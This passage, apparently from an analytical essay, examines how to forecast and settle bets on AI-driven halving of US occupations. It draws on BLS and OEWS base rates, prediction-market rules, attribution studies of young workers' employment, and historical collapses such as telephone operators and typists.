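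Those who expect collapse reply that they would predict a lag. Companies use AI for only a fraction of the work it could already do, according to Anthropic research described by Angelo (2026) in *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*. When companies cut jobs, they tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so job seekers are affected first. Karger and colleagues review a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Another, by Humlum and Vestergaard, found a similar decline in Denmark but no strong link to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

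A slow initial decline in jobs can be misleading, because employers can speed it up by replacing fewer of the workers who leave. About 12% of American customer service representatives leave each year, and their number is falling by 4.8% a year, so employers are still replacing about six in ten of those who leave. If employers stopped replacing them, the decline could come close to the pace needed to halve the occupation in five years, and could do so within a year or so.

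Some evidence suggests that a collapse is not already building. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs. He also noted that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the government's task database, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Unemployment figures could miss a hiring freeze, because graduates who can't become programmers may take other jobs, but mass replacement should show up in them.

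The lag argument fits almost any data, because someone who expects a collapse can use it to explain a flat headcount this year and again next year. It can be tested only if it comes with a date, like the one Amodei gave in 2025. Axios reports that Anthropic's economists expect the next year or two to show which of their paths is unfolding, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

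### How much weight history deserves

A forecaster with a base rate from the years before capable AI could discard it, treat it as a floor or adjust it.

The reason to discard the historical record is that no past technology could do all of an occupation's tasks and most of the tasks in neighboring occupations. If AI can do that and employers use it, past halvings have almost no bearing on how often occupations will suddenly lose half their jobs. But discarding the record amounts to being certain that both will happen. Even the AI Futures Project gives only a 35–65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028, and it says much less about how fast employers would use it. A forecaster who discards the record also has nothing to check a model against.

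The base rate is a reasonable floor because the old causes of collapse remain. Customers will still lose interest in some products, and companies will still move work abroad, whatever AI does. The true probability could be a little lower than the base rate, since cheaper services might save an occupation that would otherwise have shrunk, and revised job codes can inflate the historical count. The main weakness of using the base rate this way is that it doesn't show how much higher the true probability is.

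Adjusting is the best choice for most purposes, and a forecaster can do it explicitly. Let *q* be the probability that highly capable AI arrives in time to matter, *h* the chance that the occupation halves if it does, and *b* the historical base rate. Then

chance of a halving = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *b*.

The table uses an invented base rate of 1% and two values of *q*: the 14% that Karger's economists gave the rapid scenario, and 50%, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. The two forecasts are for different dates, so these values are only illustrations.

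| Chance of halving if AI is highly capable (*h*) | *q* = 14% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| 60% | 9.3% | 30.5% |

For an exposed occupation, the base rate contributes less than one percentage point to any of these answers, so doubling it would barely change them. The value of *h* can change them tenfold, and Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about *h*.

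History is still useful for estimating *h*, but the relevant cases are occupations whose work a machine could do completely. The number of photographic process workers took five years to halve after their technology became nearly obsolete. The number of elevator operators was still growing decades after the self-service elevator appeared. These cases suggest that *h* is well below 100% for a five-year window, even if AI can do the whole job. Someone who thinks software spreads much faster than elevators did would have reason to set *h* higher, ideally stating by how much.

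For roofers or nursing assistants, *h* may be close to *b* whatever happens to AI over the next few years, in which case the formula gives the historical rate.

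## Whether to settle forecasts on headcounts or on proof that AI was the cause

Suppose the published count of customer service representatives halves between May 2025 and May 2030. People who predicted it will want credit, but people who bet against it may argue that the jobs moved to Manila or disappeared in a recession. The winner will depend on the settlement rule written years earlier. Under a *headcount criterion*, a published employment figure settles the forecast, whatever caused the change. An *attribution clause* counts a job loss only if AI caused it.

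### Settling on a published number

The most explicit defense of headcounts is *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a 2026 post on the newsletter Empiricrafting. It proposes that AI companies and philanthropists fund betting markets on how many people will work in each occupation one, two and five years ahead, and gives four tests for a workable question.

*Verifiability* means that anyone can check the outcome. The paper's example of a question that fails this test is whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. Anyone can look up the sales, but nobody can observe what they would have been without AI. A question about whether BLS's count for an occupation will fall below some number passes. *Stability* means that someone will keep publishing the figures, measured the same way, until the question closes. *Robustness to gaming* means that no trader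 can move the result. A person with a few million dollars could distort the headcount of a small firm, but not the national count of a large occupation. The last test is *attention*, since a market produces no information if nobody trades in it.

OEWS easily passes the first test. The post also calls BLS occupational data highly stable, but this overstates their stability, because a revision of the job codes can split or merge an occupation in the middle of a bet. If BLS reclassifies an occupation, Metaculus will convert the later figures back to the 2025 codes with a *crosswalk*, a table that matches codes in one version of the list to codes in another. Ernie, who wrote the Manifold question about 18 large occupations, will deal with such changes only if they happen.

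Attracting attention is the hardest test for a contract to pass, and the Empiricrafting writers concede that contracts on unemployment have failed it so far. Long bets tie up money that could earn interest elsewhere, and one of Ernie's traders complained that the market has only one event a year to draw attention. Metaculus pays for accuracy instead of taking bets. A Metaculus staff member replied to the post that its labor tournament offers $35,000 in prizes.

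Ernie's market, *Of the top 18 jobs in the US in the year 2022*, also shows how much a headcount question depends on its deadline. Ernie will keep extending the deadline until one of the 18 occupations halves, so the market can never resolve to "none". At one point traders gave heavy truck drivers a 20% chance of being first, general office clerks 14% and customer service representatives 12%. The chances for all 18 have to add up to about 100%, even if every trader expects the first halving in 2060. They show the order in which traders expect occupations to decline, but almost nothing about whether any will collapse suddenly.

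The best argument for headcounts is that many people don't need to know the cause. A student choosing a career wants to know whether the jobs will exist, so a forecast that counts losses from AI, offshoring and everything else is more useful to her than one that isolates AI. The argument is weaker for governments, because a headcount could halve whether workers are between jobs or their occupation is disappearing. The Empiricrafting writers point out that the case for extending unemployment benefits in one sector depends on which of these is happening.

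Some questions name AI as the cause in their titles but resolve on labor statistics alone. *Before what year will AI take 50% of human jobs?*, another Manifold market, resolves if the broad unemployment rate known as U-6 reaches 50%, or if the share of adults working or looking for work drops by half from 62.5%. Neither condition mentions AI. The rules also give the second threshold as 46.9%, which is a drop of a quarter, while half of 62.5% is about 31%. Traders are therefore betting on different things depending on whether they go by the title, the wording of the rule or the number in it.

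### Asking whether AI was the cause

People who prefer attribution clauses reply that even a perfectly verifiable headcount doesn't show whether AI caused the losses. An occupation that was already losing 6.7% of its jobs every year will halve in a decade without AI, and a forecaster who said "AI will halve it" would get full marks for extrapolating the existing trend. The scores would then mislead anyone who used them to decide whose views on AI to trust.

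Employers' stated reasons for cutting jobs may overstate or understate AI's role. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reports that employers blamed AI for 55,000 US job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5% of all the cuts they reported. They blamed "market and economic conditions" for 245,000. The AI figure may be too high. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some companies cite AI because it sounds better than admitting that they hired too many people, a practice known as *AI washing*. Companies can also have reasons to leave AI out. Amazon announced more than 30,000 cuts between October 2025 and January 2026 while pushing into AI, and attributed them to trimming bureaucracy.

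A rule that relied on such statements would fail the gaming test, because press releases are easy to issue. It would also miss every job that an employer quietly stopped filling.

*How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop*, a Manifold market that closes in 2031, avoids this problem because nobody has to determine the cause. It covers 11 occupations, including lawyers, software developers, retail sales workers and chief executives. The creator will count the occupations with employment below 85% of the level BLS had projected for 2031. The market pays out according to the fraction counted, so a count of four would mean a payout of 36%.

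The title refers to drops "plausibly attributable to AI", but the rules attribute a drop to AI unless something else obviously caused it. If a war or similar event changes the whole economy for a long time, the creator will adjust the comparison, perhaps by using projections from after the event. If a clear shock unrelated to software, such as a ban on motor vehicles, hits one kind of work, that work comes off the list.

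Oddly, these rules would count 1% growth in an occupation as a drop if BLS had projected 20% growth. Job losses caused by non-AI software would count too, since the exception covers only shocks unrelated to software. Offshoring usually happens gradually, so the creator would have to decide whether it was "clearly identifiable". The creator promises not to bet in the market, which helps, but traders are still partly forecasting one person's judgment.

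An earlier version of the rules would also have removed occupations that missed their projection because of an economic crisis or a war. A commenter objected that such events affect nearly every kind of work, so the creator should keep those occupations and adjust for the change in total employment. The creator rewrote the rule. The commenter is right that removing occupations could leave almost nothing to count, but dividing by total employment isn't neutral either, because recessions hurt some occupations more than others, such as construction more than nursing. And if AI eliminated a fifth of the jobs in every occupation, each occupation would keep pace with total employment, and the adjusted rule would show no effect.

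### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A question writer could instead keep the published count and subtract the jobs that would have been lost without AI. That requires a baseline, and reasonable baselines differ a lot. The table applies three of them to a scenario in which the number of customer service representatives falls by half between 2025 and 2030.

| Baseline | Loss expected by 2030 | Loss left over |
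|---|---|---|
| BLS projection (5.3% over ten years) | 3% | 47 points |
| Average pace, May 2022 to May 2025 (about 3.6% a year) | 17% | 33 points |
| Pace in the year to May 2025 (4.8% a year) | 22% | 28 points |

The loss that remains after subtracting a trend ranges from 28 to 47 points. Both trends are almost entirely from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they may already include jobs lost to AI. If they do, subtracting them would remove part of what the question is supposed to measure. An older trend would avoid that problem, but it would either include the pandemic or end before it.

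The BLS projection also takes AI into account. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the agency's projections as an attempt to capture long-term structural change and lists AI among the things it studies for that purpose. Metaculus nevertheless uses the projection as a baseline with little or no AI. BLS expects total employment to grow over the decade, while Metaculus forecasters expect it to shrink, and Metaculus attributes most of the difference to AI.

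Old trends can also look like an effect of AI across hundreds of occupations at once. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses OEWS data to compare employment growth in 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 with how much people use Anthropic's Claude for the tasks in each. Occupations one standard deviation higher on this measure grew about 2.7% less. The same comparison for 2016 to 2019, before Claude existed, already shows a gap of 1.6%. Comparing occupations only with others in the same major group shrinks the recent gap to 0.7%, smaller than its standard error.

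### Comparing exposed jobs with the rest

The usual way to separate the effects of AI from those of a recession is to compare jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't, so that a downturn that hits both equally cancels out. BLS's exposure categories make this easier for question writers because they sort all 831 occupations in its projections into four levels, from low to very high. The categories combine three ratings of what AI could do in theory with two measures of what people use it for. BLS warns that high exposure is not a forecast of decline. The theoretical ratings also cover AI only up to mid-2023, and the categories don't distinguish between AI that replaces workers and AI that helps them.

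*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known comparison of this kind. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much a language model could speed up their tasks, and splits the workers by age.

The study found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers. The gap among young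 workers arose mostly because employers hired fewer of them, since those in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before.

A 19% shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 would barely change the headcount used to settle a forecast. If they make up a tenth of an occupation's workers, the shortfall lowers total employment by about 2%.

The harder problem is deciding how much of the 19% to attribute to AI. Employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was 18 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well cut it to 8, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Education could be a rival explanation if something other than AI has hurt graduates. But it could also be the route by which AI replaces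 people, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education would remove part of the real effect. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Other evidence in the paper points to AI as the cause. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help with them, and they are smaller for older workers. Interest rates don't obviously explain that pattern. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argued that rates are a poor explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. In a separate study based on government records, Tucker found a 12.4% decline for workers aged 22 to 24 and, according to Meng and Chen, attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still call their own results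 descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the method on periods before generative AI existed. They measured how young workers in the industries most exposed to AI today fared around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, compared with older workers and with other industries. Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by about 15% in the first episode and 18% in the second, compared with 16% recently. A question settled by this comparison would have wrongly found an AI effect in 2004.

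In the earlier episodes, exposed industries lost older workers as well, but this time employment of older workers held up. There has also been no recession since 2022 comparable to those two, and the recent gap is wider than Meng and Chen usually found in periods without one. Young workers in these jobs have fallen behind to a degree normally seen only in recessions, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

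Comparing exposed occupations with unexposed ones has another flaw, which matters more as losses grow. A representative who loses her job and becomes a nursing assistant counts as both a loss for the exposed group and a gain for the unexposed group, so the gap between the groups overstates how many jobs have disappeared.

Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, gets closer to showing whether AI was the cause. But firms choose whether to adopt, and those that do may have been growing or shrinking anyway. Firms that haven't adopted AI may also hold back on hiring because they expect to adopt it later.

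A resolution criterion can't safely rely on "the Stanford estimate", even if nobody doubts the method, because the estimate can change. With data through July 2025, the study's main estimate, which adjusted for changes at each firm, was a 13% decline. The researchers' newer, simpler measure gives 15% for the same month. They have since improved how they match job titles to occupations, which made the firm-adjusted estimates more sensitive. These changes are normal and honest in research, but switching measures would have changed the winner of a bet with a 14% threshold. The study also depends on one company continuing to share its payroll data.

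### How large an effect the studies could miss

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, has found little sign that AI has affected the labor market. Its researchers tracked the mix of occupations for 33 months after ChatGPT's release and described the results in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely moved, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise. The occupational mix was changing slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers or the internet, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT. An October 2026 update still found no link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

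The researchers say their method would clearly detect a large disruption but might miss a small one, and by that standard halving one occupation is small. Halving the number of customer service representatives would remove about 0.8% of all jobs. If the exposed group has a third of total employment, it would shrink by 2.5%. The gap between the two groups would reach nearly 4% if everyone who left found work in the other group. When Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with CPS data up to early 2026, the margin of error was about 6% on either side. Forrester's forecast could therefore come true in full and the comparison might not detect it.

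Meng and Chen also asked how much job loss such a "null result" rules out. Surveys found that between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen supposed that employers had turned every saved hour into job cuts. For the dates in the Budget Lab comparison, the saving was about 0.36 hours per hour of AI use, so employment would fall by roughly 0.36% for each 1% of working time spent using AI. The data are consistent with a fall of up to 0.39%, so they don't rule out job cuts of that size. A second comparison, following a design by Chandar, allows a fall of up to 0.45%.

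These null results can't rule out that all the time AI saved went into cutting jobs, because the cuts would still have totaled only around 2% of employment. They do count against a general collapse, since the gap would be far outside the margin of error if many exposed occupations had lost half their jobs. They are weak evidence about a single occupation, and weaker still about what will happen when people use AI for half their working hours.

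The answer to this question also depended on how the margin of error was calculated. In an earlier version of the paper, one variant of the Budget Lab comparison, which subtracted the trend from 2015 to 2019, ruled out full conversion of saved time into job losses. That margin of error used 499 random resamples. With about two million, the limit for that variant is 0.38, which is above 0.36, so it no longer rules out full conversion.

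Graduates' unemployment is easier to measure than the effect of AI on an occupation, and it hasn't clearly changed either. For June, July and August 2026, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the ADP findings, since unemployment figures can miss a hiring freeze.

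### Forecasts with a condition attached

Metaculus has tried to measure AI's role differently, by asking forecasters what would happen to US employment under certain conditions. In one question, forecasters assume that real GDP grows, which is meant to rule out a recession. In another, they assume that AI stops improving on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. The medians, from Metaculus on December 5, 2026, are forecasts of the change in total employment since 2025.

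| Condition | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9% | −2.2% |
| Real GDP grows | −0.4% | −1.2% |
| AI benchmarks stagnate | +0.9% | +0.7% |

By 2035 the first and last rows differ by about 2.9 percentage points, or roughly 5 million jobs, which is a rough measure of how much forecasters expect further AI progress to reduce employment. But BLS projects growth of 3.5% over the same decade, so the forecasters' prediction would still be 2.8 points below the BLS projection if AI stopped improving. Further AI progress therefore explains only about half of their disagreement with BLS, which weakens the case for Metaculus's use of the BLS projection as a baseline without AI.

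AI that already exists could explain some of the other half. One professional forecaster on the site expects AI's effects to be "wide and shallow" if progress stops. The factors listed under Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be* include the falling cost of running today's models, but also demographics and the low chance of a large influx of immigrants, which are unrelated to AI.

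A forecast's condition also brings other changes with it. If AI stagnated, investors might dump technology stocks, and the resulting slump would reduce employment for reasons that have little to do with automation. The listed factors include that risk, and a sister question from Metaculus, which assumes that AI funding stagnates, lists a comparison with the dot-com bust. So employment in the stagnation world may be lower than if only AI progress stopped, which would make AI's effect look too small. The GDP condition has a similar problem because it would exclude downturns caused by AI along with ordinary ones.

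Different people also answered each question, with 61 forecasters answering the unconditional question for 2035, 41 the GDP version and 48 the stagnation version. Metaculus plans to compare answers from a single group of professional forecasters, which would remove that source of noise.

No one can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. If models keep improving, no one will ever be able to score forecasts of employment in a world where they stopped. Asking about both worlds still records how much of an expected loss forecasters blame on AI, before anyone knows the outcome and has a reason to argue about it. So far, Metaculus has asked such pairs of questions only about total employment, not about any occupation.

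## How often occupations have actually halved

Nobody seems to have published a count of occupations that halved over three, five and ten years. The closest is an article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics in which Handel followed 669 detailed occupations through the OEWS figures from 1999 to 2018. He found that 21, or 3.1%, shrank by at least 50% per decade, while 55 grew by at least 50% per decade. The 21 that shrank had 1% of all jobs in 1999.

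"Per decade" here means an average pace, and the test is stricter than it sounds. An occupation counts if

(jobs in 2018 ÷ jobs in 1999)^(10/19) ≤ 0.5,

which requires it to have lost at least 73% of its jobs over the 19 years. Telemarketers lost 66%, so they don't count, even though the National Employment Matrix has them losing 51% between 2008 and 2018. The 21 are occupations that kept on halving. A forecaster needs the chance that an occupation halves in any one decade, which Handel doesn't give.

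Handel's other figures limit how high or low the ten-year rate could be. A further 58 occupations shrank by between 30% and 50% per decade, so 79 of the 669, or 12%, lost about half their jobs or more over the whole period. The 19 years make up two windows of roughly a decade each. An occupation that halved in either window and did not recover must be among the 79, and one that halved in both must be among the 21 that shrank fastest. There were therefore at most about 100 halvings (79 + 21), or 50 per window, which is 7.5% of the occupations. There were at least about 21, or 1.6% per window, because each of the 21 lost about 73% of its jobs or more, which is hardly possible without halving in at least one window. Handel's 3.1% is within this range and is usable as a ten-year base rate, but it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

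Some of the recorded halvings are probably not real. Handel left occupations off his list of the largest losers if he attributed their decline to new coding practices, but he seems to have kept them in the tally. In the tally, the occupations that lost about half their jobs or more had roughly 8.4 million jobs in 1999. His total for occupations that lost more than 45% is only 7.0 million, though it should be larger. The 21 occupations had only about 1.1 million jobs between them, too few to explain the difference, so the doubtful cases are mostly among the other 58.

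The count may also be too low. Handel could consistently follow only 669 of the 821 detailed occupations in the 2000 SOC. Officials sometimes merge a shrinking occupation into a neighboring one when they revise the list, so the other 152 may include a few real collapses.

Handel's 19 years also fall almost entirely within the calm period that Deming and colleagues found between 1990 and 2017. A base rate from the 1950s might be higher, but no comparable annual survey exists to calculate it. The tally ends before generative AI. In the May 2025 figures, Levanon sees clerical and sales occupations "breaking sharply downward" while much professional and managerial work grew faster. This is a change of direction for some of the occupations most often named in forecasts, but it is far short of a halving.

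### Big occupations halve less often

Handel breaks his results down by occupation size, but he gives shares of jobs rather than numbers of occupations. Occupations that shrank by half per decade had 4.0% of the jobs in small occupations (fewer than 50,000 jobs in 1999) and 0.3% of the jobs in large ones (more than 250,000). His list of the 30 largest losers allows a rough count of occupations. Seven of the 30 meet the 73% test. One of them, word processors and typists, had 271,310 jobs in 1999, and the other six had between 50,000 and 200,000. That leaves at most 14 small occupations that meet the test.

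| Jobs in 1999 | Occupations | Halved per decade | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50,000 | 338 | at most 14 | 4.1% |
| 50,000 to 250,000 | 227 | at least 6 | 2.6% |
| Over 250,000 | 104 | 1 | 1.0% |

The 14 occupations not on the list averaged roughly 24,000 jobs each. At that size, losing a few thousand jobs is a large percentage drop, and sampling error probably accounts for some of the falls.

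Customer service representatives have about ten times as many jobs as typists had in 1999. On Handel's list, no occupation that started with more than 530,000 jobs lost half of them, even over the full 19 years. Computer programmers (528,600 jobs, down 56%) and data entry keyers (520,220, down 66%) were the largest that did.

When something has never happened in *n* independent trials, a rough upper limit on its probability, with 95% confidence, is 3/*n*. In 2019, BLS counted 79 occupations with more than about 470,000 jobs, so perhaps 60 were above 530,000 in 1999. With no halvings among them, the limit is about 5% for a 19-year window. Occupations aren't independent, which raises the limit further. A halving of an occupation the size of customer service in five years would have no precedent in this record, but the record is too short to show whether the chance is one in a hundred or one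 in a thousand.

### Windows shorter than ten years

An occupation has to shrink by 12.9% a year to halve in five years. None of the 30 occupations with the largest losses averaged that rate from 1999 to 2018, but a 19-year average can hide a shorter, faster decline. The best lead on such declines is *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow*, from the commercial real estate website CommercialCafe. It uses OEWS data to list ten US occupations that lost more than half their workers between 2009 and 2018, and its text discusses six of them.

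| Occupation | Reported fall, 2009–2018 | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Farm labor contractors | about 1,000 to 200 | Tiny, and OEWS leaves out most of farming |
| Telephone operators | 77% | Fits Handel's counts of 50,820 in 1999 and 5,160 in 2018 |
| Choreographers | 65%, to nearly 5,100 | Small; too few jobs lost to reach Handel's list |
| Timing device assemblers | 65% | Also absent from Handel's list |
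| Computer operators | 94,730 to 34,700 | 2018 figure matches Handel's exactly |
| Executive secretaries | 1.37 million to 570,530 | Probably a coding change |

Executive secretaries supposedly lost 800,000 jobs, more than twice as many as any occupation on Handel's list, yet they aren't on it. Either Handel couldn't follow the code consistently or he attributed the decline to coding. Anyone who took the trade list at face value would wrongly conclude that an occupation with more than a million workers had recently halved in under ten years, and would set the odds of customer service halving far too high.

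The list can still be used to estimate the five-year rate, because a five-year halving that doesn't reverse also shows up as a nine-year halving. Nine years contain two five-year windows that overlap by a year, so if the list of ten is complete, at most about five of roughly 800 occupations halved per window, or 0.6%. The real rate could be somewhat higher, because comparing 2009 with 2018 misses occupations whose codes changed in between.

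| Window | Share of occupations that halved | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | about 0.6%, 2009–2018 | Rests on one trade list; misses changed codes |
| 10 years | about 3% (range 1.6% to 7.5%) | Average pace from 1999 to 2018 |
| 19 years | about 12% | Includes some coding changes |

There is no sound figure for how often occupations halve within three years. The only very fast drop that CommercialCafe describes is among farm labor contractors. Their number had never been below 700 until it fell by 74% two years before the end of the period. That is a few hundred jobs, and the survey hardly covers farms.

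CommercialCafe's ten cases are about 1.2% of occupations in nine years, well below Handel's 3.1% per decade. Changes in occupation codes explain part of the difference. Some of the rest is probably real, since Handel's list includes many factory occupations, such as textile machine operators and coil winders, that trade and offshoring had been shrinking since before 2009.

### The main cases

The table shows the average pace of six well-documented declines. The photographic figures come from BLS's projections program, and the others come from OEWS, as reported by Handel.

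| Occupation | Period | Start | End | Average annual fall | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 1999–2018 | 50,820 | 5,160 | 11.3% | 5.8 |
| Photographic process workers | 2004–2023 | 86,300 | 9,200 | 11.1% | 5.9 |
| Drilling and boring machine operators | 1999–2018 | 75,140 | 11,400 | 9.4% | 7.0 |
| Computer operators | 1999–2018 | 198,500 | 34,700 | 8.8% | 7.6 |
| Word processors and typists | 1999–2018 | 271,310 | 53,130 | 8.2% | 8.1 |
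| Telemarketers | 1999–2018 | 485,650 | 164,160 | 5.5% | 12.1 |

*Photographic process workers* developed film and made prints. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) reports that their number peaked at 86,300 in 2004 and fell to 28,800 in 2014 and 9,200 in 2023. If the number fell by a steady percentage each year between those figures, it dropped below half its peak in about 2010 and halved again by about 2016. But Molgaard, the Metaculus forecaster, dates the halving to between 2010 and 2015.

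Molgaard is describing a later part of the same decline. The 2010 revision of the SOC merged photographic process workers with the operators of processing machines under a single code, 51-9151. OEWS has no figures under that code from before the revision, so the first halving it shows is the one that came after. To get a comparable count for 1999 (76,440), Handel had to fit the older categories to the new code. The merger didn't cause the fall that Molgaard cites, because the start and end of his window both use the merged code. But it hides the occupation's peak. A forecaster in 2004 would have had to predict how long employment would take to halve from that peak, which turned out to be about six years.

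*Telephone operators* had already lost most of their work to dialing long before 1999, one exchange at a time. The 77% fall that CommercialCafe reports implies that only about 22,400 operators remained in 2009. Their number fell by about 8% a year in the decade before that and 15% a year afterward, a rate that halves an occupation in a little over four years. Apart from the photographic one, this is the best evidence in OEWS of a five-year halving.

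The number of *computer operators*, who run and monitor large computers, more than halved twice. It fell 52%, from 198,500 in 1999 to 94,730 in 2009, and then another 63% in nine years.

Typists are the largest occupation to pass Handel's test. He traces their decline to personal computers, which began to spread in the early 1980s, roughly two decades before the 80% fall after 1999.

*Telemarketers* are a borderline case. Their jobs fell by 50.9% in the projections data, from 341,600 in 2008 to 167,700 in 2018, but by 47% in OEWS, from 307,700 in 2009 to 164,160 in 2018. A bet that the occupation would halve would have won or lost depending on which official series was used to settle it. It would also have been hard to show that a machine was responsible, since BLS's researchers attribute most of the decline to "do not call" registries and caller ID, which let people avoid the calls.

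*Elevator operators* have no annual employment series, but Atkinson and Wu's figures allow a rough estimate. If the number of operators fell from 114,473 in 1950 to between 1,000 and 5,000 by about 1990, it halved every six to nine years on average, about as fast as the numbers of typists and photographic workers did later. Self-service elevators had existed for decades before the number of operators began to fall.

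The numbers of telephone operators, computer operators, telemarketers and photographic processing workers fell faster, in percentage terms, in the later years of their decline than in the earlier ones. This doesn't show that customer service jobs, which have just fallen by 4.8% in a year, will also decline faster, because these four occupations come from a list of those that collapsed. Some other declines slowed. The number of reservation and ticket agents fell by 36% between 1999 and 2009 and by 21% between 2008 and 2018, while the number of welders fell by 17% in the earlier decade and 1% in the later one. Telemarketer jobs fell by 37% in the first decade, about as much as ticket agent jobs, so the pace of decline in that decade alone would not have shown which occupation would collapse.

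### What the cases have in common

Most of these occupations were small, and almost all consisted of one task, usually named in the job title, as with typists. ITIF's *An AI Job Apocalypse* (2025) lists bowling pin setters, a clear example of a single-task occupation, next to elevator operators among the jobs that automation disrupted.

The substitute also did the whole job, and in the clearest cases customers no longer needed the worker at all. People dial their own calls, press their own elevator buttons and type their own letters. Digital photography put film processors out of work without anyone having to reorganize an office, because customers stopped bringing in film. A caller who gets a full answer from a chatbot is in much the same position, which is one reason to think that customer service has more in common with these cases than, say, nursing does. However, a customer service center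 handles many more kinds of problem than a film-developing machine does.

A good substitute isn't enough, as a longer list of survivors shows. Handel collected 27 occupations that widely read books and papers on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. None of them halved between 1999 and 2009. Between 2008 and 2018, among the 26 with figures, only telemarketers did. That comes to one halving in 53 attempts, or about 2% per decade, slightly lower than the rate for occupations in general. (The 27 are larger than average, so this is less of an embarrassment to the people who picked them than it looks.)

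Some occupations kept most of their jobs even after technology appeared that seemed able to replace them. The number of interpreters and translators grew by 49% between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation was improving quickly. Robot vacuum cleaners went on sale in 2002, but the number of maids and housekeepers barely changed between 2008 and 2018. According to Handel, tax preparers lost about 10% of their jobs over the same decade, and the occupation never had as many as 100,000 people, though one writer had credited tax software with doing the jobs of hundreds of thousands.

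Employment of computer programmers fell 41% between 2008 and 2018, which is close to a halving, and BLS attributes most of the loss to offshoring. But demand for people who write software rose throughout that decade, and the number of software engineers grew from about 910,000 to 1.37 million. A programmer whose employer gave her a broader job and a new title would have counted as a loss in one occupation and a gain in the other.

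### A longer record from Sweden

All of this evidence comes from two related US data sets, and most of it covers 19 years. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) provide a check from a separate source in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*. They took the 401 occupations described in the 1986–87 edition of BLS's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a career guide, and looked for them in the 2018–19 edition. If they couldn't find an occupation after a careful search, they recorded a 100% fall in employment. Few occupations had vanished, but typists, telephone operators, drafters, welders, butchers and precision assemblers had all declined sharply.

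They then matched 379 of these occupations to Swedish job codes, which covered 91% of Swedish workers in 1985. They called an occupation declining if US employment in it had fallen by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016, and found that 13% of Swedish employees had worked in one. For 8% of employees, the decline was linked to new technology.

A 25% fall over 32 years is a much weaker test than a halving in ten years, since it requires a decline of only 0.9% a year. So fewer than 13% of those Swedish workers were in an occupation that halved in the United States over the 32 years. Edin and colleagues set the threshold at 25% because they thought smaller declines might be errors in matching occupations between editions.

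Employment in the occupations that shrank in the United States grew by roughly 18% to 33% less in Sweden than employment in other occupations. A quirk in American job codes can't explain slower growth in Sweden, so most of the American declines must have been real.

Workers in declining occupations fared better than the word "collapse" suggests. Swedes who started out in one earned 2% to 5% less over the following decades than similar workers in other occupations, although the lowest-paid third of each occupation lost 8% to 11%. In *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026) followed more than 2.4 million Americans from 2000 to 2020 and, also using the 25% threshold, found a loss of about 5%. Both studies mostly cover slow declines, so they provide little evidence about how a five-year halving would affect workers.

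### Did anyone see the collapses coming?

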